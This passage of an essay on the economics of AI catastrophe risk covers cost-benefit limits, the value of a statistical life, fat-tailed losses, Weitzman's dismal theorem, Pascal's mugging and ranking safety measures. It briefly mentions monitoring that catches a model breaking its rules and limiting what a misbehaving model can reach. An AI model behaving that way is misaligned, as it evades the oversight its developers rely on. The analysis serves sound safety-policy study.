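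5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost, even though Shulman and Thornley chose the lowest VSL and the highest discount rate in official use. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

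The 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the world, each consistent with current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the evidence for AI consists mostly of expert guesses about systems that did not yet exist.

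### Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk

Jones takes the development of AI as given. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether a benevolent planner should allow AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. In their model, the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if things go well, but everyone dies at once if the AI has the wrong goals. Under their preferred assumptions, the planner should allow such AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. One passage of the paper gives the threshold as 0.0028%, but its table and discussion support 0.28%.

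The threshold depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001% |
| 1.5 (preferred) | 0.28% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |

When risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. People near that limit gain little from becoming a thousand times richer, so they should risk very little for it. At 1 or below there is no limit, and enough wealth can make up for a large chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that most empirical estimates for individuals are above 1, but warn that applying them to the survival of humanity is "uncharted territory".

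The 0.28% depends almost as much on another assumption, the level of consumption at which a year of life is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner's published results imply that this level is about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, or roughly a dollar a year for an American. At their preferred risk aversion, this makes avoiding extinction worth about 14,000 years of today's consumption per person, compared with the 180 years that Jones derives from the VSL. If the level were a hundredth of today's consumption, the same formula would put the tolerable risk at about 6%. The 0.28% therefore doesn't follow from what people pay to avoid small risks, and relying on it requires accepting a far higher value of life than American agencies use.

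Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI development. They use a risk aversion of 1, which favours low payments. Their low estimate of the danger combines a 1% chance of immediate extinction with a 1% chance that people cannot correct the AI later and die out after 50 years. Across all the growth and discount rates they try, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. This result is more robust than the 0.28% figure. If life at a hundredth of today's consumption is assumed to be worth nothing, the lowest payment falls from 12% to about 6%.

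### Why the three results differ

| | Jones | Shulman and Thornley | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much to spend each year | Whether one package is worth its cost | How much risk to accept, and what to pay to remove it |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $7 million | Set by assumptions about consumption |
| Future people | None in the main case | Mostly people alive today | All, discounted |
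| Effect of spending | Assumed, over a wide range | 0.1 points for $400 billion | Payment removes the whole risk |
| Result | 5.9% to 29.5% of GDP in single cases, 8.1% on average | At least $646 billion of benefit | Risk below 0.28%, or at least 10% of consumption |

Growiec and Prettner's 10% is the value of complete safety, so it would be a budget only if someone could supply complete safety at that price. Their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety also assumes that more money would buy a reasonable amount of risk reduction. Jones includes the effect of spending on risk in his model and finds that optimal spending is zero in a third of his simulations.

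The spending figures in this literature are also old. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety research alone may have used about $440 million of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, though not all of that research concerns catastrophe. Even so, a year at that rate would come to about $1.8 billion, and 1% of American GDP is more than 170 times as much.

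### From small risks to large ones

Most people who pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death could not pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk. Wealth limits what a person can pay to avoid a risk, but there is no similar limit on the compensation they might demand for accepting one. Many people would refuse any sum in return for certain death.

Jones's assumptions show where the two measures separate. Suppose that a 40-year-old expects 40 more years at the same level of consumption and values them at 180 years of consumption. Extra consumption loses its value at the rate in Jones's model, which uses a risk aversion of 2. Each figure is a share of consumption in every remaining year:

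| Risk of death | VSL multiplied by the risk | Most the person would pay to avoid it | Least the person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 45% | 31% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 47% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 225% | 69% | No amount is enough |

For a risk of 1%, the values in the three columns are nearly equal, so multiplying by the VSL introduces little error. Above about 18%, no increase in consumption would compensate this person. If a developer imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it, the compensation they would require seems a fairer measure than what they would pay to avoid the risk, which treats their safety as something they have to buy.

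A defender of premise 4 can reply that a safety measure seldom changes anyone's risk by as much as 1%. The VSL applies to the change in each person's chance of dying, which may be tiny even when the disaster would be enormous. This is a good reply for a single measure, but it doesn't help someone who believes that AI development as a whole carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and wants to know whether its benefits justify that risk.

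Even when its probability is small, extinction differs from the deaths used to estimate the VSL, because a worker who takes a dangerous job expects his children, friends and country to outlive him. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because families continue after one member dies. They argue that any extra aversion to extinction acts like a higher discount rate, and they test several rates. But raising the rate from 3% to 5% hardly changes their 0.28% figure, so this adjustment has little effect when extinction is sudden. Adding a premium to the VSL, as agencies have done for cancer, would be more direct, though nobody has a good way to measure how large it should be.

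### Weak projects in a good package

Shulman and Thornley's package returns an average of about $1.60 for each dollar, but the last dollar spent could return less than $1. If the first $200 billion achieved 90% of the risk reduction, the second $200 billion would bring only $65 billion of benefit and fail the cost-benefit test, as measure B did in the leak example.

Shulman and Thornley explain why returns on additional safety measures may fall steeply. In their illustration, the risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pathogen is 1%. Safer research would halve that risk, and so would a network that detects new pathogens in wastewater. Whichever measure comes first removes half a percentage point, and the other removes only a quarter of a point.

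Their answer to the objection is that the package passes on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so most of its parts should pass on realistic ones. Their cost estimates allow a check. With the same $7 million VSL and 7% discount rate, each part breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by the amount shown:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Break-even cut in risk |
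|---|---|---|
| US plan for biological threats | $176 billion | 1 in 3,700 |
| Waste-water detection network | $122 billion | 1 in 5,300 |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
| Measures against nuclear war | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 |

The AI and nuclear parts face by far the easiest test because they are cheap. The objection is more serious for the detection network and for any proposal to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI safety, where the best ideas would receive money first.

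### Counting future people

Jones's main case gives no weight to people not yet born, which is hard to defend if extinction is bad partly because it prevents future lives. But as that weight grows, it comes to determine the result. When Jones counts as many future people as there are people alive today, each with twice as much life ahead, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If there were a hundred times as many future people as people alive today, and each counted as much, every estimate of the benefit would be about a hundred times larger. Growiec and Prettner add that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value.

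Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on such numbers would impose extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk, and that voters would remove it from office. They would instead count what living people are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. An annual $5 from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges that help survivors rebuild. They also expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve most of what a policy built around future people would, because the cheapest measures provide most of the reduction in risk.

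Their proposal gives governments a usable number, but it makes the value of future people depend on how generous present people are. Someone who thinks future people matter in their own right will see it as a political compromise. Counting more people can only raise the benefit of preventing extinction, so it can only raise the cost-benefit limit.

### Several catastrophes at once

Suppose a society faces three possible catastrophes. It would give up 40% of its income to prevent any one of them, and preventing each costs 30%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but all three together would cost 90% of income, and few people would choose to live on the remaining 10%.

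Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that an analyst has to evaluate measures to prevent major catastrophes together. Preventing one major catastrophe costs enough to make a society noticeably poorer, which changes what it should pay to prevent the next. Preventing all of them may therefore be a mistake, even if the benefit of preventing each one exceeds the cost.

The risk of one catastrophe also reduces the value of preventing a later one, because only people who survive the first can benefit. If there is a 50% chance that an asteroid will destroy humanity next year, protection against a later AI disaster is worth about half as much. Jones notes that his model can include other such risks through the discount factor, but he thinks they are too small to change his results much.

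This effect matters more when the budget is larger. A government that followed Jones and spent 15.8% of GDP on AI risk would have to consider pandemics and nuclear war at the same time. A company deciding on a $1 billion measure can ignore the effect, because $1 billion doesn't make a country noticeably poorer.

### Losses that money may not replace

Premise 4 also assumes that money and lives can be measured on one scale. Two goods are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone may be unable to rank the survival of a language against a new hospital. If the two were equally good, adding $1,000 to the hospital's budget would make the hospital the better choice, but the extra money doesn't seem to decide the matter. The end of a culture or of humanity may be incommensurable with money in the same way.

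The usual defense of putting a money value on lives is that people already do so implicitly. A government that declines to spend $20 million on a road barrier expected to save one life has acted as if that life were worth less than $20 million. But these implied values aren't necessarily correct, or even consistent, since the same government may spend $50 million per life saved on one hazard and $1 million on another.

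A more modest defence works better. Using the value of a statistical life (VSL) requires only that small changes in individual risk have a price, and people trade those for money every day. That price covers the individual deaths a disaster would cause, but not whatever else extinction would destroy. A cost-benefit limit that ignores part of the loss is too low, so it can justify spending up to the limit but can't show that spending more would be wasteful. Other people reject the trade altogether and hold that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on others for profit. They need a limit on the risk itself, which a monetary value of life can't provide.

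### The limit for a single developer

The United States has about 340 million people. At a VSL of $10 million, the deaths of all of them would count as a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, about a hundred times what the country produces in a year. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth $3.4 trillion for the United States alone. Shulman and Thornley's estimate for the same reduction, $646 billion, is lower because they use a smaller VSL, assume that 5 in 9 people die, and discount the benefit for ten years.

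Few costs that one company can incur come close to such sums:

| Cost | Cut in extinction risk that would justify it |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 340 million |
| $500 million, the highest estimate for the two-week delay described earlier | 1 in 6.8 million |
| $40 billion, a year of Anthropic's spending on computing power at its late-2026 rate | 1 in 85,000 |
| $310 billion, 1% of American GDP | 1 in 11,000 |

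The social cost-benefit limit is finite here, but a single developer would seldom reach it by paying for a measure that lowers the risk of extinction by any noticeable amount. A developer's private limit is far lower.

The limit can rule out a safety measure that itself causes deaths, because those deaths are also valued at $10 million each. If a two-week delay postpones a treatment and 500 more Americans die, the cost rises by $5 billion, and the delay has to cut the risk by about 1 in 620,000 instead of 1 in 6.8 million. Jones reports from his earlier work that if AI greatly reduces mortality, relatively large risks can be worth taking. When there are deaths on both sides of the comparison, the VSL largely cancels out, so someone who doubts the $10 million figure can still compare them.

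The harder problem is usually knowing what a measure achieves. No test can distinguish a monitoring tool that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 6 million from one that lowers it by 1 in 60 million or has no effect. A measure may even raise the risk. One reader of the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (a shortfall of more than a thousandfold) asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The reader also pointed out that people in the field often accuse one another of making things worse, and feared that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good.

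With such a high price on extinction, almost any measure passes a cost-benefit test if someone assigns it a small positive effect, and fails if someone assigns it none. Developers can reduce this arbitrariness by measuring more immediate outcomes, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops or how often monitoring catches a model that breaks its rules. They can then rank measures by how much each achieves for its cost and choose the best. The ranking stays the same whether a life is valued at $5 million or $15 million, as long as the costs don't include lives.

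## Unbounded harms and infinite expected loss

Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. An analyst can multiply even this sum by a probability to get a budget. Premise 5 of the cost-benefit argument requires that the expected loss from every harm be finite and that the decision-maker be able to estimate it. The premise can fail even if every possible loss is finite, because losses with no upper limit can have an infinite average.

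### When an average does not exist

Suppose that an AI incident always costs at least $1 billion, and that the chance of it costing more than $x$ billion is

$$P(L > x) = x^{-a}$$

This is a Pareto distribution, and $a$ is its tail exponent. If $a$ is 1, a loss above $100 billion is a tenth as likely as a loss above $10 billion. A lower $a$ means a fatter tail. If $a$ is above 1, the average loss is $a/(a-1)$ billion dollars, which is $3 billion when $a$ is 1.5 and $11 billion when $a$ is 1.1. If $a$ is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite.

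Sorting the losses into tenfold ranges shows why. At an exponent of 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion contribute $2.3 billion to the average. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion contribute the same amount, and so does every higher range. The ranges never end, so the average is infinite. At an exponent of 1.5, each range contributes about a third as much as the one before, and the average is $3 billion.

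An analyst can always get a finite average by capping the loss, which means counting every incident above the cap as if it cost exactly that much:

| Tail exponent | Chance that an incident costs over $1 trillion | Average, $1 trillion cap | Average, $1 quadrillion cap | Average, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | $6.0 billion | $8.5 billion | $11 billion |
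| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | $7.9 billion | $14.8 billion | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | $62 billion | $2,000 billion | Infinite |

In the last row, the cap determines the budget. If an incident has a 1% chance each year, preventing it is worth about $620 million a year under the lower cap and $20 billion under the higher one. At an exponent of 1, the average is also infinite without a cap, but raising the cap a thousandfold less than doubles the capped average. In practice, then, how much the budget depends on the cap matters more than whether the uncapped average is infinite.

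Recording more incidents doesn't necessarily improve the estimate of average damage. At an exponent of 1.1, nearly half of the average comes from damage beyond the first trillion dollars, and a company with 50 incidents on file would almost certainly have seen none that large. At an exponent of 0.5, the average never settles. It typically doubles each time the number of recorded incidents doubles, because a new incident is far larger than all the earlier ones.

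The difference between fat and thin tails is also hard to detect. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares a thin-tailed distribution for global warming by the end of the century with a fat-tailed one, a version of the Pareto. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. The chance of at least 20°C is 1 in 22,000 under the thin-tailed distribution and 1 in 59 under the fat-tailed one. Pindyck knows of no data that would show which is right.

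### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In the Pareto example, the fat tail was an assumption. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance can produce one by itself. His dismal theorem combines that result with the way economists usually value consumption:

1. Let $C$ be future consumption as a share of today's. Economists often assume that its value to people is $U(C) = C^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 2, this is $-1/C$, which falls without limit as consumption nears zero. An extra dollar is then worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth.
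2. Let $y$ be the logarithm of $C$. If $y$ follows a bell curve whose spread is known, very low consumption is so improbable that the expected value of an extra future dollar stays finite.
3. Nobody knows the spread. People have to estimate it from $n$ observations and whatever they knew beforehand, whose strength Weitzman calls $k$. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible gives a distribution with a fat tail, which shrinks only like $|y|^{-(n+k)}$.
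4. To find the expected value of an extra future dollar, multiply its value at each level of consumption by the probability of that level and add up the results:

$$E[M] = \beta\int e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

Here $\beta$ is a discount for the wait and $f(y)$ is the fat-tailed distribution. As $y$ falls toward $-\infty$, $e^{-\eta y}$ grows exponentially while $f(y)$ shrinks only like a power of $|y|$. Their product therefore grows without bound, and the integral is infinite.

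People should therefore be willing to give up any amount of present consumption for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. This holds for any finite number of observations, so more research never makes the expected loss finite.

The infinity comes from consumption levels too low to survive on. With a risk aversion of 2 and an $n+k$ of 20, the product of probability and value in the far tail keeps shrinking until consumption is about 1/22,000 of today's, or roughly $2.50 a year for an American. It starts to grow without limit only below that level. The theorem therefore depends on how much worse it is to have ten cents a year than a dollar, when either amount means death.

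Weitzman deals with this by adding a floor $D$, for death, below which consumption can't fall. He derives it from a number $\lambda$ that resembles the value of a statistical life, expressed as a multiple of a person's consumption:

$$D = \bigl[1 + (\eta - 1)\lambda\bigr]^{-1/(\eta-1)}$$

Estimates for individuals put $\lambda$ at around 100, which makes the floor about 1% of today's consumption. But in this model $\lambda$ stands for the value of civilisation, or even of life on Earth, and Weitzman presumes that it is much higher. At a risk aversion of 2, his formulas imply that people would give up a share $q\lambda/(1+q\lambda)$ of their consumption to remove a probability $q$ of reaching the floor. For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe:

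| Value of $\lambda$ | Floor, share of today's consumption | Most that people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The 83% is Weitzman's own example. He concedes that a cap like this one removes the infinity, but insists that the problem remains because the result is then a very large number that depends on the cap. He also objects to ignoring events below some probability threshold, since a small, imprecisely known probability is not zero.

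Weitzman argues that the only legitimate way to avoid this result is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. A loss that affects one small part of what a society owns is limited in this way. He also worries less about asteroids, because astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and only the fittest have survived. He lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other nightmare scenarios but does not analyse them. By his criteria, advanced AI seems closer to climate change than to asteroids, because there is no record of earlier cases and no known law of nature limits the damage to part of the world.

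### What survives the criticism

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the usual utility function has absurd implications because it treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. It implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of an impact is one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive, so Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

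He also points out that the theorem does not model policy. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they make the future look bleaker but do not affect how much to spend. For a developer, the tail therefore matters only where its own measures can change it.

Nordhaus offers a practical test for the remaining cases. A city planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. It then repeats the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance eventually stops growing, the tail matters but the city can still choose a policy. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, there is no best policy.

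To see which case is more realistic, Nordhaus studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.3 to 2.4 for the most extreme ones. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only at a risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. That threshold seems one too high, because his condition uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent he estimated. With an exponent of 3, a risk aversion of 3 is enough, and for the most extreme disasters, about 2.3 is. Pindyck puts the usual range in economics at 1.5 to 4, so the data don't rule the theorem out. They are also weak evidence about extinction, since every country in them survived and could trade with others.

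Nordhaus has a better case against Weitzman's probabilities. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of 22 climate studies, which exaggerates the tail if the studies have independent evidence. In Nordhaus's example, one study has 10 observations of some quantity and another has 10,000. Averaging their upper limits gives 0.36, but pooling the data gives 0.02. Averaging experts' worst-case estimates for AI could exaggerate the tail in the same way.

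Pindyck's objection is that an extra dollar can't be infinitely valuable, even to people who are close to starving. Once its value has an upper limit, the expected benefit of a policy is finite however fat the tail is. A thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may give moderate disasters a higher probability. Applying Pindyck's formulas to several limits, at a risk aversion of 2, shows how far this reply goes. The last two columns give the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, where 1 is its value today:

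| Consumption at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

If the value stops rising at 17% of today's consumption, the thin tail does justify more spending. But in the last two rows, which use Weitzman's floors for a $\lambda$ of 100 and of 1,000, the fat-tailed result depends heavily on the cap. Pindyck is therefore right that infinite spending doesn't follow, though the cap largely determines how much spending is justified, as Weitzman argues.

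Pindyck also thinks the shape of the tail often doesn't matter. In his view, if a near-existential threat is "not totally improbable" and people can do something about it, they should, however the debate about utility functions turns out.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) examines other economists' reply that people could be willing to pay an infinite price for the first unit of protection without being willing to pay everything they have. Suppose a family expects to have as much food next year as this year, but has a 1% chance of having none. If the family values food as in step 1, the first mouthful it stores is infinitely valuable, but it should still store only about 13% of this year's food, or about 6% if the chance is 0.1%.

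Millner answers that this works only because the stored food is certain to survive. Climate policy can't guarantee anything of the kind, and stored food is useless after human extinction. A safety measure usually just makes disaster less likely, and then the total that people would pay can be infinite as well. In Millner's climate model, welfare is finite only if

$$g > 1 + \gamma(\eta - 1)$$

where $g$ measures how quickly the probability of extreme warming falls and $\gamma$ how steeply the damage rises. With both at 2, risk aversion has to be below 1.5. With the steeper damage that Weitzman estimated, it has to be below 1.15. If spending can raise $g$ enough to satisfy the condition, society should spend at least that much. If no amount of spending can, the model has no best policy short of giving up all consumption.

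Other critics deny that the tail is fat. Millner agrees that it may be thin, since physical limits may cap the warming possible by any given date, and another standard way of representing ignorance leads to a thin tail. But he shows that the theorem holds without a fat tail. If risk aversion is 1 or more and there is any chance of zero consumption, expected welfare is infinitely bad. An analyst who models human extinction as zero consumption therefore gets an infinite expected loss from any positive probability of extinction. Jones avoids this by giving death a finite value, as do Growiec and Prettner.

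Millner finds the criticism of the utility function convincing. He shows that an alternative family of functions gives finite answers even with fat tails, and that for some settings the tail then matters little. The remaining question, how bad a catastrophe is for a society, is ethical. Surveys can't easily settle it, because society's scale of value may have no lower limit even if every individual's scale has one. In such cases, a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can determine the result.

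Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular model. Those ideas have held up better than the model's result that expected loss is infinite. When experience can't put an upper bound on a harm, the value of preventing it depends mainly on how bad and how likely the very worst outcomes are, and those are the outcomes we have the least evidence about.

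### Four ways the cost-benefit limit fails

If the expected loss is infinite, a cost-benefit rule justifies any finite cost, so it no longer limits spending on safety measures. A measure that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion prevents an infinite expected loss, so under the rule a developer should buy it for $1 million, $1 billion or everything it owns. The rule would also justify shutting the company down.

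The rule also can't rank measures. Suppose one measure cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% and another cuts it from 10% to 9.99%. The remaining expected loss is infinite in both cases, so the calculation treats the two measures as equally good. A government facing infinite expected losses from both AI and pandemics couldn't use the rule to divide a finite budget between them.

Cost-benefit analysis also fails when both the costs and the benefits of a safety measure could be infinite. Some people expect advanced AI to bring unlimited benefits, for instance by protecting humanity from every other threat, so a measure that delays it might cause an unbounded loss of its own. The measure's net benefit would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Weitzman raises the same difficulty for remedies to climate change, since nuclear power and geoengineering may have fat tails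 too.

The same problem can arise when every possible gain and loss is finite. A project might have a 1 in 2 chance of losing $2, a 1 in 4 chance of gaining $4, a 1 in 8 chance of losing $8, and so on. Each outcome contributes −$1 or +$1 to the average. An analyst who pairs each loss with a gain gets zero, while one who uses the same outcomes and probabilities but counts two gains for every loss gets a total that grows forever.

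The fourth failure can occur even when the expected loss is finite. An analyst picks a cap on losses, or a probability for the worst outcome, and gets a finite budget, but cannot defend that number against one a thousand times higher or lower. The Pareto example with an exponent of 0.5 fails this way, since moving the cap from $1 trillion to $1 quadrillion raises the budget 32-fold. This is the failure developers are most likely to meet in practice, and the easiest to overlook because the calculation looks normal. Nordhaus's earthquake test can expose it. If the budget keeps changing substantially as the analyst doubles the cap or includes rarer outcomes, it reflects the analyst's choice more than the evidence.

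### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

A stranger asks for $100 and promises to use magic to save an enormous number of lives. You put the chance that this is true at one in a trillion trillion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the offer breaks even when the stranger promises to save 10 billion billion people, and the stranger can just as easily promise more. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs anything finite a person gives up by believing in God. The usual objection to Pascal is that another god might punish the belief, which is another case of infinity minus infinity.

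One response is that bigger promises are less believable. This solves the problem only if the probability falls faster than the promise grows, which is the same condition that makes the average of a Pareto distribution finite. The response seems reasonable when a stranger who wants $100 can name any number. It is harder to apply to extinction, where the number of lives comes from the size of the population.

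Philosophers call a view fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above a modest benefit that is certain. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard fanaticism is to avoid. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, your ticket offers an unimaginably long life, but your chance of getting it is less than one in a billion trillion.

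You can respond in three ways. You can accept every trade and be a fanatic. You can refuse one of the trades, and so turn down ten times as much life to avoid a 0.1% cut in your chances. Or you can hold that each ticket is better than the last but the final ticket is worse than the first, which leaves you with no consistent ranking. Beckstead and Thomas think each response has deeply implausible consequences. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it.

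The most common way to refuse a trade is to bound utility, which limits how good or bad an outcome can be. Millner cites a 1934 proof by the mathematician Karl Menger that, for any utility function without such a limit, some gamble has infinite expected utility. But with a limit, additional deaths count for less and less. Suppose the badness of $N$ billion deaths is $N/(N+1)$, which never exceeds 1. One billion deaths then score 0.5 and eight billion score 0.89. Preventing a 1% chance of the larger disaster is less than twice as valuable as preventing a 1% chance of the smaller one, though the larger would kill eight times as many people.

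The value of saving people now can also depend on what happened long ago. If eight billion people had already died in an ancient catastrophe, another billion deaths would add only 0.01 to the score instead of 0.5. Wilkinson similarly objects that rejecting fanaticism can force a decision-maker to study ancient Egypt before choosing what to do today.

Another option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. This easily answers the mugger, but the result depends on how people divide up the risk. If 1,000 training runs each carry a 1 in 2 million chance of catastrophe, a developer that considers them one at a time will ignore them all, although together they carry a risk of about 1 in 2,000. A threshold would also rule out useful measures. Many people who worry about AI put the chance of catastrophe far above one in a million, but a single monitoring tool may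 reduce it by less than that. A developer with a strict threshold could turn down a thousand such tools that together would remove a large part of the risk. If a developer uses a threshold at all, it should apply the threshold to the total risk from everything it does, not to each decision.

Pascal's mugging is therefore a weak reason to dismiss AI risk in general. A 1% chance of catastrophe is not too small to act on, just as a 1% chance of fire is not too small for a business to insure against. The objection is serious when someone justifies a particular expense by multiplying an invented probability by the value of the whole future.

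### Are the harms from AI unbounded?

Most harms that developers plan for are bounded. A stolen model can't cost its owner more than the company is worth, and a cyberattack can't destroy more than what exists. The extinction of everyone now alive is also a finite loss if each life has a finite value. At the American figure of $10 million per life, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of $800 trillion. Premise 4 may fail for such a loss, because people may reject the price, but premise 5 doesn't fail merely because the loss is huge.

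The expected loss of future generations can be infinite. If humanity faces a steady 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, it can expect to last another 1,000 years, so the future that an AI catastrophe would destroy is large but finite. But nobody knows the yearly risk. If it is equally likely to be anything between zero and 1%, the expected length of the future is infinite, because the risk might be extremely close to zero. As in Weitzman's theorem, uncertainty about a single number creates the fat tail.

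The average length of the future grows only slowly toward infinity as the minimum possible yearly risk falls. If that minimum is one in a million, the average is about 920 years, and lowering it to one in a trillion only raises the average to about 2,300. A different guess about how likely very low risks are changes the average much more. If someone gives a 1% chance to a yearly risk of one in a billion, that possibility alone adds at least 10 million years. Physical limits probably make the future finite, but they are too high to be much help in setting a budget.

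Ethical assumptions can reduce the loss. A constant discount rate of 2% makes an endless future worth about 50 years of the present, though it also makes people born centuries from now count for almost nothing. According to Millner, economic models of climate change are usually based on average welfare, and on that view adding a person has no value in itself. He prefers to count each life only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some fixed level, which reduces the effect of catastrophes but doesn't limit the value of a long and happy future.

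Extinction may not be the worst outcome. Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" in his list of exotic possibilities, and a future of misery under permanent tyranny could be worse than one without people. The number of people now alive therefore does not limit how large these harms could be either.

Premise 5 therefore holds for the harms that most of a developer's ordinary security work addresses. It also holds for extinction if only present people count, or if the decision-maker discounts the future at a rate that others accept. It fails for people who give future lives full weight, because they have no defensible estimate of how many future lives there would be.

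### Ranking measures without a price

A developer that can't price a catastrophe can still compare two ways of preventing it. Suppose it has $100 million to spend on three measures that lower the chance of the same catastrophe:

| Measure | Cost | Cut in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 0.02 percentage points |
| B | $50 million | 0.03 points |
| C | $80 million | 0.04 points |

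If the three measures don't overlap, the developer should buy A and C, which use the whole budget and remove 0.06 points, instead of A and B, which remove 0.05. As with the value of a life, the value put on the catastrophe doesn't change this ranking, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. If the catastrophe is infinitely bad, both sides become infinite and can't be ranked this way. The developer then needs an extra principle, which few people would reject, that a lower chance of the same disaster is better.

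The same reasoning can resolve some cases of infinity minus infinity. In the earlier example, a delay is worthwhile, however bad extinction is, if it lowers the risk of extinction from the developer's own models by more than it raises the risk from a rival's. This works because the outcome is the same on both sides, so it doesn't work if the risk is extinction on one side and the loss of an unlimited benefit on the other.

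Ranking safety measures by how much they lower the probability of catastrophe is safe only if they address the same catastrophe or equally bad ones. Cutting the chance of a million deaths by 0.1 percentage points is not as good as cutting the chance of extinction by the same amount. The measures also mustn't make the remaining catastrophes worse, and their costs have to be finite and comparable. Finally, someone has to estimate how much each measure lowers the probability, at least relative to the others. If one tool stops twice as many dangerous actions of the same kind as another, a developer can rank them without knowing the total risk, though the ranking may be wrong if the tools miss different kinds of attack.

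When harms differ in size, the comparison has to cover the whole range of losses. A measure that halves the number of incidents and changes nothing else also halves the chance of exceeding any given loss, so everyone who prefers less harm should prefer having it, whatever cap they use. Many real choices are less clear. Return to the incidents with an exponent of 0.5 and a 1% yearly probability. One measure halves the number of incidents, perhaps through better testing. Another leaves their number unchanged but raises the exponent to 1, perhaps by limiting what a model can reach when it misbehaves:

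| | Half as many incidents | Exponent raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss above $2 billion | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 trillion | 0.016% | 0.001% |
| Expected loss prevented each year, $1 trillion cap | $0.31 billion | $0.54 billion |
| Expected loss prevented each year, $1 quadrillion cap | $10 billion | $20 billion |

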